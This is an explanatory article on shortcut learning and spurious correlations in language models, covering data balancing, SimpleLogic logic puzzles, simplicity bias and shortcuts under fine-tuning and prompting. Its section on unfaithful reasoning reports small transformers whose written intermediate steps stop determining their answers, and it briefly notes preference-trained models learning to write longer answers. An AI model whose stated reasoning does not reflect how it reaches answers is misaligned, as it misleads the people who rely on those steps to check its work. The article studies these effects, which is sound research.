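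Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing can help models generalise. Román Jaimes, for example, had a language model rewrite premises so that the two-word phrases most predictive of a label in SNLI would appear with conflicting labels. The dilemma is an argument against expecting such methods to remove every correlation.

### Should a model learn default assumptions?

Even if a good middle level exists, Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that anyone should want it, because readers constantly need defaults like the one in the president example. They cite estimates that only 12% of the information a text conveys is explicit. Readers assume, for instance, that someone who receives a gift is happy, that an elephant is taller than a zebra and that Brasília is the capital of Brazil.

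All of these defaults have exceptions. The person may not have wanted the gift, and Brazil had a different capital before 1960. Each default is a correlation that can lead a model to wrong predictions, so thoroughly balancing the data would mean trying to remove it. A model trained on the balanced data would have no basis for predicting that a gift will please someone, though a competent reader would expect it to.

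Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that a model would need a default for text that doesn't mention the year, even if balancing could remove the general association (Joe Biden is the president) and leave the precise one (he was the president in 2022). They grant that defaults mislead people too. Many people think Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, perhaps because a country's biggest commercial city is so often its capital. Schwartz and Stanovsky also make an exception for social stereotypes, such as links between gender and profession, where they want models to have no default.

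Unlike the others, this argument supports the conclusion that some correlations should stay in the data, not that they can't be removed. It is also a reason to stop calling these correlations spurious, since a model that lacked them would understand language less well. But a model should not be confident in a default assumption when the context neither confirms nor rules it out.

Schwartz and Stanovsky give an example of such overconfidence. They gave a sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa-large the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for finding the most influential words all put "great" or "surprise" among the top three. Schwartz and Stanovsky note that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is. They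 also suggest that the task is partly responsible, because a classifier that has to choose between "positive" and "negative" isn't penalised for guessing.

### Logic puzzles without annotators

Everything so far has involved text whose meaning depends on context or on people's habits. Zhang and colleagues removed both. Their puzzles, which they call SimpleLogic, use English words in fixed templates, and the correct answer follows from logic alone. Each puzzle has a list of facts about Alice, a list of rules, and a query. The label is "true" if one can prove the query from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Here is a small puzzle of this kind:

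- Facts: Alice is kind. Alice is tired.
- Rules: If kind and tired, quiet. If quiet, happy. If rude, sad.
- Query: Alice is happy.

The facts and the first rule prove that Alice is quiet. The second rule then proves that she is happy, so the label is "true" and the proof takes two steps. If the query were "Alice is sad", the label would be "false", because nothing proves that she is rude. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules, so Alice could be both kind and rude.

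A SimpleLogic puzzle uses between 5 and 30 adjectives from a fixed list of 150. Each rule has one to three conditions and one conclusion. A puzzle has at most four times as many rules as adjectives and takes at most six steps to solve.

In the main version of the dataset, a program first picks the number of adjectives, facts and rules at random. It then fills in the facts, rules and query at random and works out the label by applying the rules until they prove nothing new. No person writes a sentence or chooses a label, but the number of rules still predicts the label. The query was provable in 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of the puzzles with 80 rules.

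The reason is that this kind of logic is monotonic, meaning that adding a rule or fact can complete a new proof but never break an existing one. As a program adds random rules or facts to a puzzle, the set of provable statements grows or stays the same, so a query is more likely to be provable when there are more of either.

Zhang and colleagues call a property like this a statistical feature, meaning a statistic of the puzzle that correlates strongly with its label. They also found the link between rule count and label in puzzles generated in two other ways. In one, the program assigns "true" or "false" to the adjectives first and then writes rules to fit. They conclude that statistical features are inherent in logical reasoning problems and will appear in any dataset not deliberately constructed to avoid them.

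Monotonicity describes what happens when someone adds rules to one puzzle. Whether the rule count predicts the label across many puzzles also depends on how a program generates them. A program could choose the label and the rule count independently, then select puzzles that fit both. The rule count would no longer predict the label, although the logic would be the same. So monotonicity explains why simple generators produce the correlation, but it does not make the correlation unavoidable.

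### Can a puzzle generator remove them all?

Zhang and colleagues are also pessimistic because there are too many statistical features to remove. Some are less obvious than the number of rules. A rule with three conditions is harder to use than a rule with one, so puzzles with long rules tend to have fewer provable queries. They measure this with a "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per statement, with a fact counting as one. The small puzzle above has two facts and three rules, which contain 3, 2 and 2 adjectives, so its branching factor is (2 + 7)/5 = 1.8. Features can also be combined, and some may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

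They then estimated how much computation it would take to remove known features by generating extra puzzles and discarding the surplus. They wanted half of the puzzles with any given number of rules to be provable, without changing the size of the dataset or how common each number of rules was. For puzzles with up to 80 rules, they had to generate 5.6 million puzzles, ten times as many as they needed, which took 20 hours on a 40-core processor. For puzzles with up to 110 rules, they would have had to generate more than 100 times as many as they needed.

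Balancing several features together requires even more puzzles. Suppose 97.5% of the puzzles in some group are provable and 2.5% are not. Making a group that is half unprovable then requires starting with 20 times as many puzzles as it will contain. The table shows how quickly the number of puzzles needed grows for one combination of values.

| Puzzles that have | Share provable | Minimum puzzles to generate, relative to the number needed |
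|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
| the same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

These figures are minimums, since other combinations may be even more lopsided. But they apply only to the method of generating puzzles blindly and throwing most of them away. A program that encodes the rules of logic can build balanced puzzles directly.

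Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, did this with the SimpleLogic generator by making small edits that reverse a puzzle's label and leave its obvious statistics nearly unchanged. Their program makes a provable query unprovable by removing facts or rules until the proof fails and adding others to keep the puzzle about as complex. It makes an unprovable query provable by adding one rule that completes a proof and removing another rule with the same conclusion. The table shows how strongly three features correlate with the label, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

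| Feature | Original puzzles | Edited puzzles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the query's adjective appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

Combining the edited puzzles with the originals nearly removes the correlations because the two groups have opposite biases, and it doesn't require the enormous surplus that Zhang and colleagues needed. A model that could tell the groups apart might still use the number of rules to predict answers within each one. Vompa and Tammet also warn that a model may be able to exploit more complicated features that remain.

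Other designs rule out whole families of features at once. *RobustLR* (2022), a set of logic problems for testing language models, pairs each set of facts and rules with similar numbers of statements for each label. If the numbers are equal, no statistic of the facts and rules alone, however complicated, can predict the label. Only features that involve the statement can, such as how often its adjective appears as a conclusion.

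Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generate multiple-choice puzzles with a program that builds a complete proof for every option, then breaks all but one of the proofs by removing or negating a single randomly chosen statement. A model can't find the answer by counting rules, because all options share the same list of rules. They claim only that the design "substantially limits" shortcuts.

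*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) uses an even simpler task, equivalent to finding the next step in a proof when every rule has one condition. In randomly generated problems, the goal was nearly always one or two steps away. The researchers wrote a generator that spreads these distances evenly and is meant to make known heuristics useless. A small network trained on its output did almost perfectly on problems from all three generators they tried. The approach got harder to scale as the problems grew, but it shows that a model can learn a method that works outside its training data without every conceivable correlation being removed from that data.

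None of these designs proves that no statistical feature remains, and it is hard to see how any could. Consider the property "some rule concludes the query, and all of its conditions are facts". It meets the definition of a statistical feature because it correlates strongly with the label, but it is also a correct one-step proof. Many partial methods lie between counting rules and carrying out a full proof. They are right more often than chance, and there is no clear point at which a statistic becomes reasoning. Removing every property that predicts the label would mean removing provability itself, which is Schwartz and Stanovsky's dilemma again. Removing only the rule count and other crude statistics is achievable in SimpleLogic, where a program can compute the label of any edited puzzle. For ordinary text, a person or another model has to judge the new label, which can introduce new biases.

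Zhang and colleagues object to statistical features only in logic, where the correct method never depends on how often things occur together. They expect a sentiment classifier to learn that "happy" goes with positive reviews, a correlation that *Competency Problems* would count as spurious.

### Correlations that a model may not use

All three arguments are about data, and a model doesn't have to use every correlation in its training data. *Competency Problems* offers some evidence that models do pick up the weaker ones. It tested a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI, using inputs that contained only a single word. For each label, it compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to that label and the 50 with the weakest. The model's predicted probability of the label was higher for the strongly linked words than for the weakly linked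 ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral.

For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The paper suggests that the smaller dataset explains this, though the two models also differ. It also acknowledges that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same words in a sentence.

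A model can also solve a task without using a spurious correlation in the data. Zhang and colleagues worked out by hand a set of weights with which BERT solves every SimpleLogic puzzle by applying the rules step by step. With these weights, BERT doesn't use the number of rules, even though that number predicts the label. But when they trained BERT on the puzzles in the usual way, it did use the number.

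## Why would a model learn the correlation instead of the rule?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answers a low probability. Using any pattern that helps predict the training labels lowers the loss, which helps explain why BERT made some use of the number of rules in each SimpleLogic puzzle from the previous section.

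Gradient descent, the method used to train nearly all neural networks, explains much of why a model would learn such a pattern even though a rule that is always right would lower the loss further. For each weight, it computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. A network tends to learn a pattern sooner if it can capture the pattern by changing a few weights than if many weights must change together.

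### A shortcut that competes with XOR

Suppose each input consists of three numbers, x₁, x₂ and s, each of which is 1 or −1. The label y is the XOR of the first two: 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. All four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally common. The third number, s, is a shortcut that equals the label in 95% of the examples. The simplest model for this task multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

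f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃s

The model predicts 1 if f is positive and −1 if f is negative. Its loss on an example is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−yf)). Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, but with many possible answers instead of two. When all the weights are zero, the model gives each label a probability of 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693.

At that point, the size of the gradient for a weight is half the average of y times the weight's input. For x₁ the average is 0, because x₁ equals the label in exactly half of the examples, and the same is true of x₂. For s, the product is 1 in 95% of the examples and −1 in the other 5%, so the average is 0.9 and the gradient is 0.45. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) shows that, in general, the first step moves the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which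 the logistic loss halves, where p is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label.

Training therefore starts by raising w₃ and leaves the other two weights alone. A model that uses only the shortcut does best when it gives the label that s indicates a probability of 0.95. Its loss is then

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.199,

so the shortcut alone removes 71% of the loss.

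A weighted sum cannot learn XOR, but a network with a hidden layer can, by building the product of x₁ and x₂. If that product were already an input, its initial gradient would be 0.5, slightly larger than the shortcut's. The network learns the shortcut first only because the shortcut is already an input, while the product has to be built. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose the product enters f multiplied by two small weights, u and v. The gradient for u is then 0.5 × v. If v is 0.01, the gradient is 0.005, one-ninetieth of the shortcut's.

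Learning the shortcut also weakens the pressure to learn the rule, because examples the model already predicts well contribute little to the gradient. The last column of the table gives the gradient that the ready-made product would have once the model uses the shortcut as well as it can.

| Examples in which the shortcut is right | Initial gradient for the shortcut | Lowest loss with the shortcut alone | Remaining gradient for the rule |
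|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.375 |
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.199 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.056 | 0.020 |
| 100% | 0.50 | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |

The example suggests that a model learns the shortcut first but may go on to learn the rule. At 95% agreement, the exceptions are only one example in twenty, but they account for 0.150 of the remaining loss of 0.199. A model can reduce that loss by learning the rule as long as the data contain exceptions, but at 100% agreement learning the rule would not lower the loss any further.

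*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), gives an example in which the correlation and the rule agree on every training picture. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training data could have shown that shape was what mattered. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that appeared to distinguish subtle colours in a maze but were actually smelling the paint.

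The location shortcut is itself an XOR, since a shape is a star if it is in the top right or bottom left. But the network received pixels, not coordinates, so it could find the answer by adding the brightness of two corners and subtracting that of the other two. How easy a pattern is to learn therefore depends on the form of the input. It also depends on the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual type for images, could not have taken this shortcut.

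### How strong is the preference for simple patterns?

Simplicity bias is the tendency to learn simple patterns first, or to learn only those. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by building datasets in which some features were simpler than others by a fixed definition. The simplest feature put all positive examples on one side of a number line and all negative ones on the other, so a single cut separated them. In the complex features, positive and negative examples alternated along the line in five or seven stretches, so separating them took four or six cuts.

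Shah and colleagues found that when every feature predicted the label perfectly, neural networks used only the simplest one. They tested this by replacing a feature's values with values from other examples. Replacing the simple feature's values reduced the networks to guessing, while replacing the values of all the complex features at once had no effect. The result held even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones. Yet when the simple feature was missing from the data, the networks learned the complex features with 100% accuracy. Likewise, when four image networks were given pictures of a handwritten digit above a car or a truck, they used the digit and ignored the vehicle.

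The networks relied on the simple feature alone even when Shah and colleagues made it right only 95% of the time and kept the seven-stretch features perfect. The networks scored about 95% on new data when they could have scored 100%.

This result complicates the second lesson of the XOR example. The same networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data, so they got most of the exceptions right there but not in new data. They probably memorised the training exceptions. Getting an exception right lowers the loss by the same amount whether the network memorises it or learns the rule, so exceptions favour learning the rule only to the extent that memorising them is harder.

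The evidence for language models is less direct. In their survey, Du and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models learned a shortcut in the first few training iterations, and that this affected whether they later found better features. They also cite evidence that models generalised much better after longer fine-tuning. We would expect both findings if models learn shortcuts first and the remaining examples slowly correct them.

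### What counts as simple?

The claim that networks learn simple patterns first is circular unless "simple" is defined without reference to what networks learn first. Shah and colleagues' definition meets this requirement but is hard to apply outside toy datasets. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several others, including patterns that a smaller network can learn, patterns that vary slowly as the input changes, and patterns that a short computer program can describe. Researchers have not agreed on a definition. Paren expects the definitions to coincide in most practical cases, while *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) stresses that they are not equivalent.

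The order in which language models learn patterns is fairly clear. Models of different sizes and designs first learn which word tends to follow which, then patterns of three words, and so on, according to *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study how models change during training. But *Position* also warns that models may actually prefer frequent patterns, which tend to be simple. Both explanations usually fit shortcuts, since a word like "nobody" is a simple clue and, in SNLI, a reliable one.

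The preference also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses two-layer linear networks. In these networks, ordinary gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. An idealised version of Muon, a newer training method, learns them all at the same speed, so it finishes the weakest first. The theorem covers only very simple networks, but it shows that neural networks do not inherently learn patterns in order of strength.

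Paren's own experiments suggest that the type of network matters too. They use parity, a generalisation of XOR in which the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the inputs is odd or even. About half of the inputs matter, and the network has to work out which half. There are 252 possibilities for ten inputs and 184,756 for twenty, and getting part of the subset right gives no clue to the label. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models, learned well despite noisy labels but had trouble learning large parities, even perfectly predictive ones. An older and simpler type of network showed the opposite pattern. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the type of network may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results suggest that transformers have trouble learning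 patterns that are accurate but complex, and this weakness would make a model stay with a shortcut.

### Shortcuts can persist when the rule is easy

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Nagarajan and colleagues studied tasks in which the rule and the shortcut are equally simple, but only the rule is always right. In the smallest version, each example has two numbers. One always equals the label, and the other equals it with probability p. A classifier that separates the two labels by the widest possible margin would ignore the second number, and gradient descent would reach that classifier if it ran forever.

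In any finite time, however, some reliance on the shortcut remains. At the start of training, the loss is high on every example, so the first steps build the correlation into the weights. Later, the model gets nearly every example right and the gradients are tiny, so removing the correlation takes extremely long. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the influence of the shortcut relative to the rule shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Going from a thousand steps to a million would roughly halve it. The influence is larger when p is larger, and it disappears when p is 1/2.

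A model that relies partly on a shortcut can still give correct answers. As long as the shortcut contributes less than the rule, the rule decides the prediction even when the two disagree. The model is at risk of error when the shortcut is strong in training, or when it takes more extreme values in use than in training.

The second mechanism they identify resembles the memorisation in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. In image data, they found that a classifier needs larger weights to fit more examples. It can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the real features only to correct the few exceptions. Gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights, so it favours this solution over applying the rule to every example.

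To test whether frequency matters by itself, Nagarajan and colleagues took an image dataset in which a shortcut was right half the time and duplicated the examples where it was right until they outnumbered the others ten to one. The copies added no new information, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut.

### What BERT learned from logic puzzles

SimpleLogic is a harder and more language-like test. Zhang and colleagues knew that BERT could represent the rule, because they had worked out by hand a set of weights that does so. With these weights, the first of BERT's twelve layers sorts the text into facts, rules and a query. Each later layer applies every rule whose conditions hold, which extends the proofs by one step. This version of BERT solves every puzzle that takes up to ten steps, four more than SimpleLogic requires, using a small fraction of its weights.

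They then trained BERT in the usual way on puzzles from two of the generators in the previous section, the one that starts from random rules ("rules-first") and the one that starts from the labels ("labels-first"). Either generator could in principle produce any SimpleLogic puzzle. Each dataset had 560,000 puzzles, split equally among proof lengths of zero to six steps. Zhang and colleagues also made a variant of the labels-first dataset whose puzzles tended to have more alternative proofs.

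| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Labels-first variant | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

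Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of puzzle it had trained on. On six-step puzzles of the other kind, the rules-first model scored 57.3%, where chance is 50%. Training on both kinds did not help with the variant, where the score was 55.2%. The labels-first model did better on six-step puzzles of the other kind than on two-step ones, but a model that works through a proof should not do better on longer proofs.

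To test for one particular shortcut, Zhang and colleagues used the rules-first puzzles that they had balanced for the number of rules. The original rules-first model's accuracy at six steps fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on these puzzles. It must have been using the number of rules, or something that goes along with it. A model trained on the balanced puzzles did better on labels-first puzzles, with 68.1% at six steps instead of 57.3%. Removing one shortcut helped, but it left most of the problem in place. (Vompa and Tammet later retrained models on puzzles balanced for several features.)

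Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, since the correct method works on every puzzle regardless of how it was generated. That is right if learning to reason means learning the whole method. But the rules-first model scored at least 96% on labels-first puzzles of up to three steps, so it may have learned a method that works for short proofs and used statistical clues for longer ones. We can't tell from the scores whether it did this or relied on a large collection of good statistical clues throughout.

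The experiment shows that a small model that has to answer in one pass can fail to learn a rule it is able to represent, even from hundreds of thousands of correct examples. A larger model might learn the rule, and a model that writes out its steps has an easier task. It only needs to learn to find one rule whose conditions hold, write down the conclusion, and repeat. The results for single steps are mixed. On one-step puzzles of the other kind, the rules-first model scored 99.8%, but the labels-first model scored only 66.9%.

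### When a model skips its own steps

Writing out steps helps only if the model uses them. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers to solve arithmetic problems by writing one intermediate step and then the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For 2 × 9 − 19, the model should write 18 − 19 and then 96.

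The researchers put errors in the two million training examples. In some, they replaced a number in the problem, and in some, the result in the intermediate step. The final answer always matched the original problem. A model could therefore predict the answer from the written step, which takes one operation, or directly from the problem, which takes two. To find out which the model used, they changed the written step and checked whether its answer changed too.

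When the data had no errors, both methods worked perfectly, and the models used the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, which here favoured the method they wanted because it took one operation instead of two. They also found that when the original problem took three operations, models tolerated more errors in the written steps before abandoning them, which supports this explanation.

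The outcome was different with errors in 10% of the written steps but only 1% of the problems. The model first learned to rely on the written step, which gave it about 90% accuracy. Then, for a while, it spread its probability almost evenly over all answers whenever the step and the problem disagreed. Finally, it calculated the answer directly from the problem and reached about 99%. As in the XOR example, the model learned the simple pattern first, and the exceptions then made the more complex one worth learning. But here the simple pattern was the intended reasoning. The model still wrote the step, but the step no longer had much effect on the answer, so a reader can't rely on it to explain the answer, even though calculating directly from the problem isn't a spurious correlation.

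Wang and colleagues also tested problems that contain a shortcut. These had the form (a − b) × c, modulo 38, where some values of c narrow down the answer regardless of a and b. If c is 0, the answer is 0. If c is 19, it is 0 or 19, and if c is 2, it is even. On these problems, changing the written step had less effect on the answer, and the model more often gave the right answer after a wrong step. Wang and colleagues conclude that shortcuts make models more likely to skip their reasoning.

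This part of the evidence is weak, because a model that follows its steps faithfully would show the same pattern. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever else is in the step. If the three values of c are equally common, replacing the number in the step at random would leave a faithful model's answer unchanged in about 52% of these problems, compared with about 8% of all problems. The measurements can't show that the model was skipping anything unless they account for that difference.

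The experiments with errors don't have this flaw, but they use tiny models trained only to predict the next piece of text. Wang and colleagues leave reinforcement learning, which developers use to train reasoning models, to future work.

### When training does end in the rule

Some networks do learn the general rule from their training examples. The best-known cases come from research on "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to get new ones right. The standard task is modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers modulo 97. The network sees the answers for some of the 9,409 (97 × 97) possible pairs of numbers in training and has to work out the rest.

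XOR is the same task with a modulus of 2, and in both cases knowing only one of the numbers doesn't help predict the answer. If the first number is 50, every answer from 0 to 96 is still equally likely. The only simple clue that helps with new pairs is that swapping the two numbers doesn't change the sum, so a network can do little except memorise the answers or learn something close to the rule. High accuracy on new pairs is therefore much better evidence of a general rule than it was in SNLI, where a model could get new examples right by noticing the word "nobody".

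Grokking also shows that a network that appears to have stopped improving may still be learning the rule. Paren describes similar findings for parity. The loss barely moved for a long period while small changes in the weights gradually built up to the solution, and then the networks learned the task. A researcher who stopped training during that period would have concluded that the network couldn't learn parity.

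Most language tasks have clues that are right much of the time. In this respect they are more like SimpleLogic, or XOR with the third number added, than like modular addition, which has no shortcut that is right 95% of the time. Whether a model gets beyond the clues depends partly on how often its training data contradict them. MultiNLI has very few examples that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic.

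## Do shortcuts appear in both fine-tuning and prompting?

Shortcuts appear in both fine-tuned and prompted models, but the most direct comparison suggests that a correlation in a prompt has less effect than the same correlation in training data. Fine-tuning often shows a model many thousands of labelled examples, so even a weak clue has many chances to affect the weights. A prompt contains a handful of worked examples at most, so prompting looked like a way to avoid shortcuts, and Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended it in 2022. The shortcuts that researchers have since found in prompted models have several different causes.

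### One date can decide the label

Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, planted a shortcut in the data used to fine-tune text classifiers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small set of added ones. In one experiment, they inserted a single date, such as 2018-06-11, at a random place in every training text of one class and in no texts of the other class. They then tested the classifier on 25,000 texts that all contained a date.

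| Model | Texts assigned to class 0 | Texts assigned to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, for comparison | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Trained with dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Trained with dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The date determined about 98% or more of the predictions, regardless of the rest of the text. We would expect this from the XOR example in the previous section, because the date matched the label in every training example. Few real datasets contain a clue that matches the label this consistently.

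Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried weaker correlations, including a series in which only half of the texts in one class had inserted tokens, though these made up 10% of each affected text. They compared accuracy on clean test texts with accuracy on texts that had the tokens in the same places as in training. For film reviews, the tokens raised the accuracy of the smallest model, which has 22 million weights, by 7 to 20 percentage points, and that of Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion, by less than one point. Llama may still have used the tokens, because a model that already gets nearly all clean reviews right has little room to improve.

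The results also depended on LoRA's rank, a setting where higher values mean more trainable weights. With one inserted token, a higher rank made the smallest model rely on the token more, but when the tokens made up 10% of the text, a higher rank usually made models rely on them less. Mateos Salles and colleagues present their results as a weakness of LoRA, but their main experiments compare LoRA settings with one another, so they don't show that ordinary fine-tuning would do better.

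### Training on whole answers

Developers of chatbots mostly train on whole answers, not class labels. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* tested three ways of doing this:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
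- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) also learns from good and bad answers, but they don't have to come in pairs.

The researchers applied each method to three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights. They planted a pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples and tested the models on a wider range of questions. The table gives the accuracy averaged across the three models, first for 10% and then for 90%.

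| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage; the preferred response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |
| Questions about a passage; correct answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage; the answer is never in the first 30% of the passage | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% | 30.2% → 29.0% |
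| Maths; correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Maths; correct solutions contain "the", "number" or "in" | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |

More affected examples often made the models less accurate. On two of the study's nine planted patterns, nearly every model scored close to zero throughout. On the other seven, accuracy fell in 12 of the 21 comparisons and rose in nine, and only four of the falls were larger than five percentage points.

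These scores measure whether a pattern did harm, not whether the model learned it. A model that adds a needless year to every answer can still be right, and the word "the" does not lower its score. A model that learns to reply "no answer" will get most questions wrong. The maths problems with restricted answers are a milder case. The researchers kept the answers small by adding a last step, such as dividing by 20, so the training solutions still showed correct reasoning. That may be why SFT models did not get worse when trained on more of them.

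The paper concludes that preference methods (DPO and KTO) hold up better in maths and SFT does better on questions about a passage. But SFT went through the data three times, and the other two methods only once. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, was also about seven times DPO's and four times KTO's. SFT probably changed the models more, which would make them more sensitive to whatever was in the data. The experiment can't separate the effect of these training settings from the effect of the methods.

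Preference training also has a well-known shortcut that arises without anyone planting it. The same paper cites earlier findings that models sometimes learn only to write longer answers. Length can correlate with quality in the preference data without causing it.

### Sentence structure as a clue

Grammar can also provide a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspected that models learn to associate sequences of parts of speech with subject areas. For example, a model might associate the adverb, verb, name and participle in "Where is Paris located?" with geography. In their main illustration, a model answers "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern but no meaning.

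The researchers first created the correlation themselves by fine-tuning OLMo 2, a family of openly available models, on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. For countries, one version was "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the kind of fact.

The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights and had also received instruction training. It completed 94% of the facts correctly when the sentence had the pattern from training. Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy (93%). A pattern from a different kind of fact lowered accuracy to 40%. Random words in the familiar pattern lowered it to 13%, so the Paris example is not typical of this experiment.

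The fall to 40% shows that the model used the pattern, but it is less clear that the model should have ignored it. A sentence that says only that two things are associated does not specify how they are related. Someone might be associated with a country, a birthplace and an employer. In the training data, the sentence pattern was the main clue to which relationship the question was about, so a careful reader would have learned to use it too.

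Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same problem in existing models, without training them further. They used prompts from FlanV2, a large collection of instruction data, for judging the sentiment of tweets and for natural language inference. They tried several wordings for each item, and counted a wording as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it didn't. They then replaced words with synonyms and measured accuracy again.

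| Model | Tweets, familiar wording | Tweets, unfamiliar wording | Inference, familiar wording | Inference, unfamiliar wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% | 61% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% | 44% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% | 53% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% | 84% | 81% |

The sorting would produce part of these gaps. A model that has just failed with one wording will probably fail again after someone swaps in a few synonyms, whether the cause is grammar, vocabulary or something else. Shaib and colleagues also look for a second sign of reliance on grammar: high accuracy on familiar patterns even when the words make no sense. GPT-4o shows this on inference (89%), but OLMo 2 7B does not on tweets (15%).

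OLMo 2 7B is also the only one of the four models that the researchers could confirm was trained on the two datasets, so they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models. Their evidence that training can create a link between grammar and subject area is therefore much stronger than their evidence that such links cause errors in widely used chatbots.

### The same correlations in training and in prompts

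Most studies examine either fine-tuning or prompting, which makes it hard to compare the two. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests the same correlations in both. It uses reviews of shoes, films, and restaurants and other businesses, and looks at concepts instead of single words. For example, "salsa", "burger" and "Thai steak" all indicate the concept of food. If most reviews that mention food are positive, a model might treat any mention of food as a sign of praise.

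They measured this with a difference between differences. For two labels, the bias for food is

(accuracy on positive reviews with food − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (accuracy on negative reviews with food − accuracy on negative reviews without it).

Suppose that when reviews mention food, the model's accuracy is 3 points higher on positive reviews and 4 points lower on negative ones. The bias is then 3 − (−4) = 7 points. A value near zero means the concept doesn't push the model towards either label.

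For fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the original reviews, then trained it again on a biased version in which every review that mentioned the concept had the same kind of label. For prompting, they gave GPT-3.5 eight examples in each prompt. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept all had one kind of label and the four without it had the other. In the balanced prompts, the concept did not predict the label. The table averages their results for 12 concepts, ignoring the direction of the bias.

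| Model | Average bias with original data or balanced prompts | Average bias with biased data or prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 3.6 points | 4.4 points |

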